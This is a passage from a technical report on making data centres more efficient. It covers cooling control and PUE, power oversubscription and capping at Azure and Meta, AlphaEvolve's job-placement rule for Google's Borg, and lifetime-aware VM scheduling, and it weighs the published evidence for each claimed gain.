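The percentages in the last column are measured against different baselines, some of them small. In the rooms that Zhan and colleagues tested, the air-handling units had used only about 4.4% and 6.0% as much energy as the servers, so the savings equaled about 0.7–1.2% of the servers' energy use.

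Measured trials remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. NTT Data and Daikin scheduled a July 2026 start for a trial of software that predicts server heat and adjusts cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

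### From saved energy to computing power

If power is the only thing limiting a site, the extra computing from a lower PUE is:

extra computing = (old PUE ÷ new PUE) − 1

At the illustrative PUE of 1.12, Google's 15% reduction in overhead would make 1.6% more power available to computers (1.12 ÷ 1.102 − 1). With a 100-megawatt connection, their supply would rise from 89.3 to 90.7 megawatts. The extra power could supply about 30 of Meta's GB200 racks, each with 36 accelerators, ignoring the network and supporting servers they would need.

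The same reduction would free more power for computing at an inefficient site. At the survey average of 1.54, it would allow 5.6% more computing. At Google's fleet average of 1.09, it would allow about 1.3% more, and removing all overhead would allow 9% more. If cooling is still three-eighths of Google's overhead, eliminating all cooling energy would allow about 3.2% more. The 1.09 already includes savings from any AI control Google now uses, so those savings can't be counted as a future gain.

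These calculations use average PUE over a year, but a power connection must be large enough for the hour of highest demand. Meta planned to use 2.7 megawatts at each of its 3-megawatt main switchboards for computing equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical systems. Ardestani and colleagues report that cooling could briefly need more than the planned amount in summer. Luo and colleagues found the smallest savings in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had fewer choices. An operator that sizes its fleet for the hottest days could therefore gain less than the average saving implies. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Zhan and colleagues saw larger savings as server load rose.

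Saved power adds no computing if the operator has no more chips to install or nowhere to put them. Meta's power plan had room for about 86,000 GB200 accelerators, but other limits, such as the number of connections each network switch can handle, kept the site to about 83,000. Power saved at a chiller can also run new servers only if the switchboards and panels that feed them can carry it. The plan left 13% of Meta's main switchboards with less than 50 kilowatts spare, about enough for one more GB200 rack.

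A site that can't add accelerators may still be able to run its existing ones faster. Meta had planned to limit each GB200 to 960 watts. Measurements after installation showed spare power, and its engineers found they could raise the limit to 1,020 watts. This 6% increase improved performance by 2–3%.

### Fitting more general servers under one limit

Power oversubscription can add more computing than better cooling can. But if too many servers are busy at once, they can trip a circuit breaker, which cuts power to everything it feeds. An overloaded breaker takes some time to trip. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a power panel may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but a 40% overload can trip it in a minute. Software can use that time to *cap* the servers, which means slowing them until their power draw is safe.

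A company that knows what its servers are doing can decide in advance which jobs to slow. Facebook oversubscribed its data centers by 8% this way, according to *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues, 2020). A public cloud provider usually can't see inside its customers' virtual machines, so Kumbhare and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's Azure, trained two models to make predictions about each new one. One predicts whether people will be waiting for its results, as they would with a website, and the other predicts how heavily it will use its processor at busy times, which largely determines its power draw.

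An algorithm created training examples by labeling past virtual machines as user-facing if their processor use over five weekdays followed a strong 24-hour cycle, which suggested that people were using them during the day. The models then learned to predict this label, and the level of processor use, from information available when a virtual machine arrives, such as its size and the customer's past activity. The model that predicts the label correctly identified 99% of the user-facing machines. When a prediction is too uncertain, the scheduler treats the virtual machine as user-facing and allows for it using all its processor capacity.

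The software uses the predictions to decide where to place virtual machines and which ones to slow down. The scheduler spreads heavy users across different *chassis*, which are groups of servers that share power supplies. It also tries to give each server a mix of user-facing and background work, so that each server usually has some work that can safely be slowed. If a chassis approaches its power limit, the software first halves the speed of the processor cores doing background work, then raises it again as far as the limit allows. If halving their speed isn't enough, the hardware slows everything.

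Past power readings determine how low the limit can go. Suppose 10,000 readings include one of 2,900 watts and two of 2,850, with all the others lower. A limit of 2,890 watts would have required capping once. A limit of 2,840 watts would have required it three times, cutting power by 60 watts once and by 10 watts twice. The method keeps lowering the limit until capping would be too frequent or too severe, then adds a safety margin. The difference between this limit and the power originally set aside can be used for more servers.

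Kumbhare and colleagues estimated that this would raise oversubscription at Azure from 6% to 12%, allowing roughly 6% more servers on the same power supply. That would save $75.5 million in construction and equipment at one 128-megawatt site, or $28.1 million if Microsoft treated every outside customer's work as user-facing and slowed only its own background jobs.

The new method protects user-facing programs by slowing background jobs. In a ten-minute test on one server, with a 230-watt cap in force throughout, the older method slowed all the cores equally and raised the 95th-percentile response time of a user-facing program by 18%. The new method kept the response time close to normal, but a background job took 28% longer. Capping is meant to be rare in normal operation, so the average slowdown should be much smaller.

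These experiments used the same hardware and software as Azure's production servers, but ran in isolation, and the 12% estimate came from past records. Microsoft had only started to deploy the system. This is good evidence that the method can protect user-facing work, but weaker evidence of how many servers Azure actually added.

### Power limits on AI servers

Large training runs leave less room for this approach, so Meta planned from the start for a lower power limit on every accelerator. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that their site could power about 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 watts each, or 86,000 at 960 watts. At the lower limit, each would run about 4% slower, but together they would do about 11% more work. The plan also assumed 8% oversubscription of the computing equipment.

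A still lower limit would have reduced the gain. In the team's simulations, a 900-watt limit made each accelerator 12% slower, and the cluster's total output was only 6% higher than at 1,200 watts. The best limit depends on the work, because large matrix multiplications slow down as power falls, while steps that wait for data from other machines are hardly affected. The 11% gain is a projection for 86,000 accelerators. By the same figures, the 83,000 that Meta installed would give about 8%, before the later increase to 1,020 watts.

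Once the site was running, Meta used a program called Dimmer to keep it within its power limits. Dimmer measures the load on each power device every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. When a device reaches about 97% of its limit, Dimmer gradually reduces the power of the accelerators that device feeds. It spreads the reduction evenly because the accelerators in a training run wait for one another. Taking 10 watts from each of 1,000 accelerators saves as much power as taking 100 watts from each of 100, but the second option slows the whole job to the pace of those 100. Dimmer also considers job size to protect the largest training runs.

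Dimmer follows fixed rules rather than a learned model, so its benefits are not evidence for AI control. They do show how heavily capacity depends on accurate power data. The power sensors in Meta's racks consistently read too high, and relying on the uncorrected readings would have left usable power idle. Meta corrected them by comparing them with readings from more accurate sensors at the power panels.

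Training also causes swings in power use, which PUE doesn't capture. When thousands of accelerators pause to exchange data, their power use drops and then jumps back, which can endanger the grid and the site's own equipment. Meta tested software that fills the pauses with meaningless calculations, drawing up to 800 watts per accelerator. This removed the swings caused by training and slowed the real work by less than 3%. But the electricity used for these calculations still counts as computing power in the PUE, even though they are useless.

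Inference offers more opportunities to save power without losing speed. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested power caps on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. When answering one reasoning query at a time, each accelerator drew about 420 watts, so caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains that this is true of any cap above the actual draw. A 400-watt cap saved power without reducing speed, because the accelerator was mostly waiting for its memory. At 300 watts, output fell to about a third. But when the same hardware handled four requests per second, it used the least energy per *token* (a word or piece of a word) under the 300-watt cap, 4% less than under the 400-watt cap.

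A fixed cap can therefore do nothing, help or do serious harm depending on the work, so its effect is worth predicting. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes a controller for services that read queries on some GPUs and generate answers on others. It uses a model calibrated to the hardware to set power separately for each group. In tests on a single server with a standard workload, the system produced 17.6–22.4% more tokens per megawatt of planned power, counting only tokens that met response-time targets. The chip vendor's own power-saving profile gained 11.4–11.8%, so a little over half of the improvement was available without the new controller.

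## The placement rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's fleet

Borg now places jobs across Google's fleet partly by a rule that AlphaEvolve found. Novikov and colleagues announced in May 2025 that the rule had been in production for over a year and that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Anyone can check how the rule works because Google has published its code, but there is much less evidence for the 0.7% figure.

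### Packing jobs by processor and memory

Novikov and colleagues treat placement as bin packing with two resources. Each machine is a bin with some free processor (CPU) capacity and memory, and each job is an item that needs some of both. Borg has to place each job as it arrives, without information about later jobs. The aim is to strand as little of either resource as possible.

Besides these two resources, Borg's real decision depends on other factors, such as how much disk space and how many network ports a job needs. According to Verma and colleagues, the score favors machines where Borg would have to stop fewer other jobs, and it spreads work across power supplies so that one failure does less damage. It also favors machines that already have the job's program files. Installing those files took about 80% of the typical 25-second startup time in 2015.

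AlphaEvolve worked on only one part of this decision. It had to write a function that takes four numbers (the CPU and memory a job needs, and the CPU and memory a machine has free) and returns a score. Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives.

### From the simulator to the fleet

The search started from Borg's production rule. AlphaEvolve's language models changed its code, and a simulator of Google's data centers scored each version on past snapshots of the fleet's jobs and machines. The team then tested the new rule on recent snapshots that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, so Google installed it across the fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulated result.

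This is a stronger test than most searches of this kind have had, partly because the old rule was hard to beat. Google DeepMind research executive Pushmeet Kohli says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution* that some of the company's best researchers and engineers designed its scheduling rules. Testing on recent snapshots also guards against overfitting.

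But Novikov and colleagues leave out most of the details an outsider would need to judge the test. They don't name the simulator or give the number of snapshots, the exact quantity the simulator scored, or the size of the simulated gain. Google already had a suitable simulator in 2015, called Fauxmaster, which runs a complete copy of Borg's central control code with simulated machines instead of real ones. Verma and colleagues write that engineers used it to find out how many more jobs of a given type would fit in a cell, and whether a planned change would force out important jobs.

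It is also unclear how much the evolutionary search contributed. On two mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve did clearly better than a simpler method that gave the language model the same starting program every time. The team reports no such comparison for scheduling, where the answer was a function of a few lines. Repeated requests to a language model might have been enough to find it.

### How the rule scores a machine

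The rule first calculates how much of the machine's free capacity the job would take:

c = CPU the job needs ÷ CPU the machine has free

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory the machine has free

It then combines the two shares:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Because of the minus sign, the machine with the smallest sum gets the highest score.

The first part of the sum, c + m, lies between 0 and 2 for any machine with enough free capacity for the job. It is small when the job would take little of that capacity, so it favors machines with plenty of room.

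The second part, m/c + c/m, measures how badly the job's proportions match those of the machine's free capacity. A square can't be negative, so (c − m)² is at least 0, which means that c² + m² is at least 2cm. Dividing both sides by cm gives:

c/m + m/c ≥ 2

The two sides are equal only when c = m. The job then takes the same share of both resources, so the remaining capacity keeps the same proportions. The sum rises to 2.5 if one share is twice the other, and to 4.25 if it is four times the other. The rule needs both fractions because either one alone would reward a mismatch in one direction.

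Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines could run it.

| Machine | Free CPU | Free memory | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| B | 8 cores | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |
| C | 32 cores | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | −2.25 |

The rule ranks C first and B last. B has 8 gigabytes free for every free core, while the job needs only 2 per core, so B is better suited to memory-heavy jobs. For example, eight jobs that each need 1 core and 8 gigabytes would fill it exactly. If the 4-core job goes to B instead, 4 cores and 56 gigabytes remain. Only four of the memory-heavy jobs would then fit, and they would take every remaining core and strand 24 gigabytes. Placing the job on A or C would keep the ratio there at 2 gigabytes per free core.

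The formula contains no numbers fitted to Google's data. CPU and memory count equally, and all four terms have the same weight. The rule is therefore less likely to depend on quirks of the snapshots than one with many adjustable settings. But AlphaEvolve chose the formula's form based on how well it performed on Google's jobs and machines, so it may work less well on another company's fleet.

### Why the roomier machine wins

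A and C match the job's proportions equally well, so the choice between them depends on c + m. AlphaEvolve's rule chooses C, whereas a rule that packs tightly would choose A and save C's space for a larger job. In this respect, AlphaEvolve's rule resembles Borg's original scoring method, which spread jobs across machines and which Google's engineers sometimes called "worst fit".

The published code calculates c and m by dividing what the job needs by what the machine has free, so a low value means the machine has plenty of room. The code is easy to misread because it calls these values "residuals", a word that usually means what is left over. A reader who takes them as the shares left over would think a low value means a tight fit.

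Extra room can outweigh a moderate mismatch. A machine with 32 cores and 128 gigabytes free has twice as much memory per core as the job needs, but it scores about −2.69 and ranks above A. With 256 gigabytes free, it would score about −4.41 and rank below A. No amount of room makes up for a severe mismatch, because c + m is always between 0 and 2. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine ranks below every perfectly matched machine, even one that the job would fill completely.

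For very small jobs, the score depends almost entirely on the proportions. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a core. For a task that needs 0.1 cores and 0.2 gigabytes, A and C nearly tie at −2.03 and −2.01, while B scores −4.27.

Novikov and colleagues don't explain why favoring roomy machines reduces stranding. One possible reason is that later jobs have more chances to correct an imbalance on a machine with plenty of space. Another is that Borg's other objectives already push toward tight packing, and the new rule offsets some of that.

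On its own, the rule would readily start using empty machines. An empty machine with 64 cores and 128 gigabytes would score −2.125 for the 4-core job, higher than all three machines in the table. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026), which tested packing rules on data from Microsoft's Azure, found promise in rules that start using another machine only when a job doesn't fit on any already in use. This doesn't conflict with Google's result, because the study tried to minimize the total time that machines spend in use, whereas Google aimed to strand less capacity on machines it already runs.

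Google needs to keep some machines empty. Ling and colleagues explain that the largest virtual machines need most or all of a physical machine, and that empty machines let Google install security updates faster. Borg's other objectives may keep enough machines empty, but Google hasn't published how it weighs those objectives against AlphaEvolve's score.

### Why Google could trust a short program

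The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even a function that returned random numbers would never send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. A bad function could still waste capacity or leave no room for large jobs, but a simulator can reveal those problems before a rollout.

Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network like Decima's would make the choice. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison.

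Kohli puts less weight on performance. He says that a typical reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" on job scheduling, but that if something broke, nobody would know how to debug it. He may have been talking about such agents in general rather than the one in Google's comparison. Either way, Google's engineers seem to have wanted readable code even if it performed slightly worse. With this rule, an engineer can use a calculator to work out why Borg passed over machine B.

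### What the 0.7% measures

The 0.7% is capacity that would otherwise be stranded. In a cell of 10,000 machines, it equals 70 extra machines. Google writes that the rule recovers this capacity "continuously", which means that the gain lasts, not that Google gains another 0.7% every year.

At the imaginary 100-megawatt site described earlier, raising the allocated share of machines from 80% to 80.7% would increase output by 0.9%, from 27 to about 27.24 quintillion operations per second. This assumes that the additional jobs use as large a share of their reservations as existing jobs do.

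Going by the S&P Global figure, Google's data centers drew about 4.8 gigawatts on average in 2025, so the 0.7% of the fleet that the rule put back into use corresponds to roughly 34 megawatts. This is not an energy saving. Busy machines draw more power than idle ones, so the rule probably raised Google's electricity use slightly while getting more work done.

Novikov and colleagues don't say how they measured the gain. Google has measured packing both by adding simulated virtual machines until no more fit and by removing machines until the jobs no longer fit. The same rule could show a different percentage under each method.

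It is also unclear how the figure combines CPU and memory. A rule that recovers 1% of the memory and 0.4% of the CPU averages 0.7%, as does a rule that recovers 0.7% of each, but the second would be more useful to a company short of CPU.

The comparison behind the figure matters even more, because the gain is small. A before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence, since a large purchase of machines with more memory per core might shift stranding by more than 0.7%. Running both rules on the same snapshots of the live fleet would give much stronger evidence, as would keeping the old rule in some cells. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether they did either. They also don't report a margin of error or how much the gain varied between cells or over time.

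The 0.7% figure is still plausible. Google's hand-written hybrid and the rule that Li and colleagues found both beat tight packing by at least 1%, so a further 0.7% over a well-tuned production rule is a modest claim. Google also had reason to check that the rule worked, since a bad one would have wasted its own machines. The published evidence is good enough to conclude that the rule helps, but not to treat 0.7% as a precise measurement.

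### Losses that an average can hide

A rule that does better than the old one on average can still do worse in some cells. If it recovered 1% in nine-tenths of Google's cells and lost 2% in the rest, the average would still be 0.7%.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models do write rules with this problem. The main test used requests to AI models on Azure. A rule had to fill a batch of fixed capacity with the most valuable requests, accepting or rejecting each one as it arrived without knowing how many more would come. Claude Opus 5 wrote rules using two days of data, and the researchers then tested them on five later days against a first-come, first-served rule.

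When the search optimized average performance, the new rules did about 30% better than first come, first served overall but worse on 7.5% of the request streams. The losses were mostly on short streams. The rules rejected low-value requests to save space for higher-value ones, which never arrived on the short streams. Adding difficult examples to the search didn't fix this, because the search still scored rules by their average performance.

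Karimi and colleagues instead compared the new and old rules on each stream:

difference = cost of the new rule − cost of the old rule

A positive difference means the new rule did worse. The search minimized the average of the worst 5% of these differences. If that average is negative, the overall average must be negative too, so the new rule is better on both measures. Rules found this way did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain was smaller, at about 12%.

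The same study suggests that packing carries less of this risk. On a task that placed Azure virtual machines, rules optimized for the average still improved on the old rule across the worst 5% of cases. Optimizing for the worst cases made that improvement 25% larger and raised the average gain by 14%. These results make large hidden losses in Google's fleet less likely, but only a breakdown by cell could rule them out, and Google hasn't published one.

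### Repetitions of the figure

No outside group appears to have checked the 0.7%. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the figure without a new measurement in December 2025, when Google offered the system to some of its cloud customers. InfoQ (2025) also reported the figure and attributed it to Google. Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year lists newer infrastructure results but has no figure for Borg. The 0.7% therefore dates from May 2025 or earlier, and Google's mix of machines and jobs has probably changed since then.

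Outsiders could test the formula. It takes minutes to program, and Google has released records of real Borg workloads, starting with a month of data from 2011. They could also run their own searches with AlphaEvolve, which has been open to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Such tests could show whether the rule packs better than standard alternatives, but they couldn't reproduce the 0.7%, because that figure depends on a production rule and fleet snapshots that Google hasn't published.

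### What the rule leaves out

The rule's only inputs are CPU and memory, so the published evidence doesn't show that Google recovered any GPUs or TPUs. Novikov and colleagues don't claim that "0.7% of Google's fleet-wide compute resources" means 0.7% of the company's AI chips came back into use. AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training time came from a separate change to a matrix calculation.

The phrase "compute resources" is also ambiguous. If it covers only CPU and memory, the 0.7% figure doesn't directly apply to accelerators. If it also covers accelerators, the 0.7% would be an average over the whole fleet, and the gain on the CPU and memory that the rule manages could be larger.

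The rule could have indirectly let Google use more of its accelerators. At Alibaba, some GPUs sat idle because their machines had too little CPU capacity left to run GPU jobs. If Borg places ordinary jobs on machines with accelerators, a rule that keeps CPU and memory in balance might leave enough of both for jobs that need the accelerators. Google hasn't reported such an effect. Large training jobs would probably benefit least, because they tend to take up whole machines, which leaves few choices about how to pack jobs together.

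The rule also doesn't account for how long jobs will run. Two machines with the same free CPU and memory get the same score, even if every job on one will finish within the hour and the jobs on the other will run for months. Adding a short job could delay when the first machine becomes empty, but it wouldn't affect when the second one does.

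## Predicting how long virtual machines will run

A scheduler can pack machines better if it can predict which jobs will end soon. Microsoft and Google both try to do this for the virtual machines (VMs) on their clouds. Customers don't tell the provider in advance when they will shut a VM down, so the scheduler has to rely on a model trained on past VMs.

### Why lifetime matters

*Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions*, a 2023 Microsoft paper by Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues, gives a simple example. Each VM takes up 1/k of a machine. First k − 1 short-lived VMs arrive, then one long-lived VM, and together they fill a machine. The sequence repeats until k machines are full. Once the short-lived VMs end, each machine holds a single long-lived VM, so all k machines stay in use while mostly empty. A scheduler given the lifetimes in advance would put the k long-lived VMs on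 one machine and the short-lived ones on the other k − 1, which would soon be free.

Suppose k is 10, the short-lived VMs last 1 hour and the long-lived ones last 100. The first scheduler keeps 10 machines in use for 100 hours, or 1,000 machine-hours. The second uses one machine for 100 hours and nine for 1 hour each, or 109 machine-hours.

Real lifetimes vary even more than this. The median VM in Barbalho and colleagues' Azure data lasted about 16 minutes, but the average was more than a day. At Google, 88% of VMs last less than an hour, but Ling and colleagues found that these VMs account for only 2% of the processor time that VMs occupy. Packing efficiency therefore depends mostly on where the scheduler puts the small minority of VMs that run longer.

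### What predictions can guarantee

Barbalho and colleagues also proved how much predictions can help in the worst case. They defined cost as the total time that machines are in use, and compared it with the cost of the best placement by someone who knew every VM in advance. The result depends on μ, the longest lifetime divided by the shortest. Without predictions, no scheduler can guarantee a cost that grows more slowly than μ times the optimum. With imperfect predictions, a simple algorithm can guarantee:

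expected cost ≤ constant × αβ × log(αβμ) × expected optimal cost

Here, a VM can run at most α times as long as predicted, and β limits how far a prediction can exceed the VM's average lifetime. The algorithm sorts VMs into classes by predicted lifetime and gives each class its own machines. Each class covers lifetimes twice as long as the one before.

If lifetimes range from one minute to 30 days, μ is 43,200, but its logarithm (base 2) is only about 15. The guarantee is still loose because the constant in the proof is 64. Even with α and β both equal to 1, the theorem only rules out results worse than roughly 1,000 times the optimum. The theorem explains why predictions help, but it doesn't show how much Azure would save.

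Underestimating how long VMs will run is more harmful than overestimating it. The limit on overestimates has to hold only on average, while the limit on underestimates has to hold for every VM. If even a tiny share of VMs can run far longer than predicted, there are cases where every algorithm does at least μ/4 times as badly as the optimum. The scheduler can't identify the long-running VMs in advance, so it scatters them across many machines, as in the example with k machines.

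### Azure's algorithm and the simpler rule it deployed

Barbalho and colleagues turned this idea into a more practical algorithm called *Lifetime Alignment*:

1. A model puts each new VM into a class by predicted lifetime. The simplest version has two classes, divided at two hours.
2. The scheduler classifies each machine by the longest predicted time remaining for any VM on it. A machine's class can therefore change as time passes and VMs come and go.
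3. A long-lived VM goes to a machine of the same class, and specifically to the fullest one with enough room. If there is none, it goes to the fullest suitable machine of another class.
4. A VM in the shortest class goes to the fullest machine with room, whatever that machine's class, because it will soon be gone.
5. The scheduler starts using an empty machine only if the VM fits nowhere else.

In simulations with perfect predictions, lifetime-aware algorithms packed VMs 3–5% better than Azure's earlier rule. In one test, Lifetime Alignment raised *packing density*, the share of processor cores on non-empty machines that VMs have reserved, from 82.1% to 85.1%. A method given all future requests in advance reached 90.1%, so knowing lifetimes gave a little over a third of the possible gain.

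Most of this improvement disappeared when the simulation used the model's real predictions. The two-class version then packed about 1.5% better than the earlier rule, and a version with many classes gained almost nothing. The many-class version beat the two-class version only when average precision, a measure of accuracy, reached about 97%. Azure's model scored 59% on this measure in production.

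Microsoft deployed a simpler rule instead. Azure's scheduler applies a series of rules, each narrowing the choice of machines for the next. The earlier packing rule sorted machines into three groups by how tightly the VM would fit and favored the tightest group. The new rule, DPBFR, uses five groups for VMs that the model labels long-lived and keeps three for the others. Long-lived VMs therefore get a tighter fit, and later rules still have plenty of machines to choose from when placing the others.

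DPBFR doesn't try to match the lifetimes of VMs on the same machine, so a wrong label does little damage. When a prediction arrives too late, Azure treats the VM as short-lived, and DPBFR gives it the old three-group packing. This default would be risky for an algorithm that matched lifetimes, because underestimating a lifetime does more harm than overestimating it.

The simulated gain from DPBFR was 0.6%. In production, Barbalho and colleagues studied ten clusters over three months and found that the machines chosen for long-lived VMs were 2% more densely packed on average. They measured density at the moment of each placement because changes in demand distort most other measures. They don't describe a control group, and some increase was almost inevitable because the rule was designed to pack these VMs more tightly. The increase also doesn't show that Azure needed fewer machines overall,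 so the simulated 0.6% is probably a better guide to the total gain. Even that would be valuable. By one estimate the team cites, a 1% improvement in packing can save a large provider hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

A later stress test showed that ordinary simulations can miss cases where prediction errors require many extra servers. In *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues (2025) studied a large cloud that uses DPBFR with predictions of both lifetime and processor use. When they replayed samples of real requests, prediction errors required about two extra servers on average. When they searched for the worst combinations of requests and errors consistent with production data, the errors required as many as 16 extra servers for a sequence of 200 VMs. The search doesn't show how often such combinations occur. In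 the search, lifetime errors alone didn't increase the risk of overloading servers, but errors in predicted processor use did.

### Why one prediction isn't enough

Lifetime Alignment predicts each VM's lifetime once, when the VM arrives. Ling and colleagues point out that even a very accurate model will then make a mistake on most machines sooner or later. Suppose that 1% of the VMs a model labels short-lived are actually long-lived. If a machine receives n such VMs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is long-lived is:

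1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model wrongly predicts a short life for 1% of VMs, the chance that a machine gets at least one such VM among 70 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. That one VM can keep the machine from becoming empty for months. A more accurate model only delays the problem. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance reaches 50% after about 700 VMs, and a machine can host that many over time if most of them last less than an hour.

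The scheduler can also make the mistake worse. After a VM runs longer than predicted, Lifetime Alignment still treats its machine as one that will soon be empty, so it sends new long-lived VMs elsewhere. The machine stays in use anyway, and the new VMs may occupy another machine that could have been empty.

*Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* shows how errors in predicted VM lifetimes affect placement methods, using about 4.6 million Azure requests. With perfect predictions, the best method placed each VM on a machine whose existing VMs would end at about the same time. It lost its advantage as the errors grew, while two-class Lifetime Alignment was less affected. When errors were very large, one of the best methods was First Fit, which ignores lifetimes and puts each VM on the longest-running machine with room for it. But the test included only VMs that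 started and ended within a 14-day period, so it left out the longest-lived VMs, for which good placement matters most.

### Predicting again as a VM ages

Google's LAVA updates its predictions while VMs run. It treats a VM's lifetime as a probability distribution instead of a single number. Suppose 90% of VMs of a certain type last 1 hour and 10% last 100 hours. The average is 10.9 hours, which is wrong for all of them. But once a VM has run for 2 hours, it must be one of the long ones, with 98 hours left.

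In general, the scheduler needs the average remaining lifetime of VMs that have already lasted as long as this one:

expected time remaining = average of (lifetime − time so far), among VMs whose lifetime exceeds the time so far

In one of Google's examples, a VM's expected lifetime is 0.2 days when it starts. If the VM is still running after a day, its expected remaining lifetime rises to 4 days, and after a week it rises to 10 days.

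Google calculates this with *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The inputs include the VM's location, its size, whether Google may interrupt it, and how long it has run so far. To train the model, engineers turn each past VM into several examples, at 12.5% of its lifetime, 25% and so on, each labeled with the time the VM had left. The model outputs the average time remaining for a VM of a given age, not a whole distribution, and the scheduler runs it again when the VM is older.

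When VMs first arrive, the model identifies 70% of those that will last more than seven days, and 99% of the VMs it puts in that group belong there. Accuracy then dips slightly, apparently because the model distinguishes poorly between very short running times, but it improves considerably by the time a VM has reached 40% of its eventual lifetime.

### What NILAS, LAVA and LARS do

Ling and colleagues built three scheduling algorithms on these predictions. The first, NILAS (non-invasive lifetime-aware scheduling), tries to put each VM on a *host*, or physical machine, that will be in use for at least as long as the VM. For each possible host, it calculates:

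added time = max(VM's predicted end − host's predicted end, 0)

A host's predicted end is the latest of the updated end times predicted for its VMs. A new VM expected to last 5 hours would add no time to a host expected to stay busy for 6 hours, but would add 70 minutes to one expected to be empty in 3 hours and 50 minutes, so NILAS prefers the first host. It groups these added times into bands, such as 60–90 minutes, and uses Borg's packing score to choose among hosts in the same band.

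Borg compares hosts on one objective at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. NILAS comes just before the packing score, near the end of the sequence, so it can't override more important objectives, such as spreading related work across machines that are unlikely to fail together. That position made NILAS easier to add to a working scheduler but limits how much it can help.

NILAS can still make poor placements when predictions are wrong. If a VM runs longer than expected, the time its host is expected to become empty moves later, so NILAS places more long-lived VMs there. If some of those also run longer than expected, the host may never become empty.

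The second algorithm, also called LAVA (lifetime-aware VM allocation), deals with this by mixing lifetimes. It sorts VMs into four classes: under 1 hour, 1–10 hours, 10–100 hours and 100–1,000 hours. An empty host takes the class of the first VM it receives and then normally accepts only VMs of that class. When VMs occupy more than 90% of the host's processor capacity or memory, it starts "recycling", and LAVA fills any new gaps only with VMs from shorter classes. These usually finish before the original VMs do, even if their predicted lifetimes are somewhat wrong.

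After all the original VMs have ended, LAVA moves the host down one class and fills its gaps with even shorter VMs, repeating this until the host is empty. If the host is still occupied after its deadline, at least one prediction was too short, and LAVA moves the host up a class.

LARS (lifetime-aware rescheduling) decides the order in which to move VMs off a host that Google wants to empty. Google can move a running VM to another host with an interruption of at most a few seconds, but each move takes up capacity on both hosts. LARS moves the VMs with the longest time remaining first, so some of the others end before they have to be moved. *DVLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba also uses migration to correct poor placements of long-lived VMs.

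### What ran in production

Google has run NILAS in production but has tested LAVA and LARS only in simulation. Across 24 simulated groups of hosts, NILAS raised the share of empty hosts by an average of 6.1 percentage points over Google's existing scheduler, and LAVA raised it by 6.5. Two-class Lifetime Alignment, using Google's model but without updated predictions, raised it by 5.0. LARS reduced the number of migrations by 4.3% and 4.6% in two tests, but these assumed perfect knowledge of lifetimes, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

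With perfect predictions, NILAS gained 9.5 points and Lifetime Alignment 7.5. Perfect predictions never need updating, so the difference must come from something else, such as the finer time bands that NILAS uses. It therefore doesn't support Ling and colleagues' conclusion that updating predictions is better than predicting once. Better evidence for that conclusion comes from a separate simulation, in which NILAS did significantly worse when the researchers turned off the updates.

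For production, engineers built the model into the Borg program. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, explain that separate prediction servers would have run on machines that Borg manages, so a failure in one system could have brought down the other. The built-in model typically takes 9 microseconds per prediction, compared with 7 milliseconds for Azure's prediction servers, so Borg can update many predictions each time it places a VM. Google tests each new model together with each new version of Borg, and retrains the model about once a month because its accuracy slowly declines.

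NILAS has been in production since early 2024. Before the wider rollout, Google ran five pilots on pools, groups of hosts reserved for one family of VMs. The C2 family gives each VM a fixed share of a host, while E2 lets VMs use each other's idle capacity.

| Pilot pool | Comparison | Change in share of empty hosts |
|---|---|---|
| C2, first | Half the hosts with NILAS, half without | +2.3 points |
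| C2, second | Half the hosts with NILAS, half without | +2.7 points |
| C2, third | Half the hosts with NILAS, half without | +9.2 points |
| C2, fourth | Whole pool, against a forecast | +4.9 points (0.5 to 9.2) |
| E2 | Whole pool, against a forecast | +6.1 points (1.9 to 10.0) |

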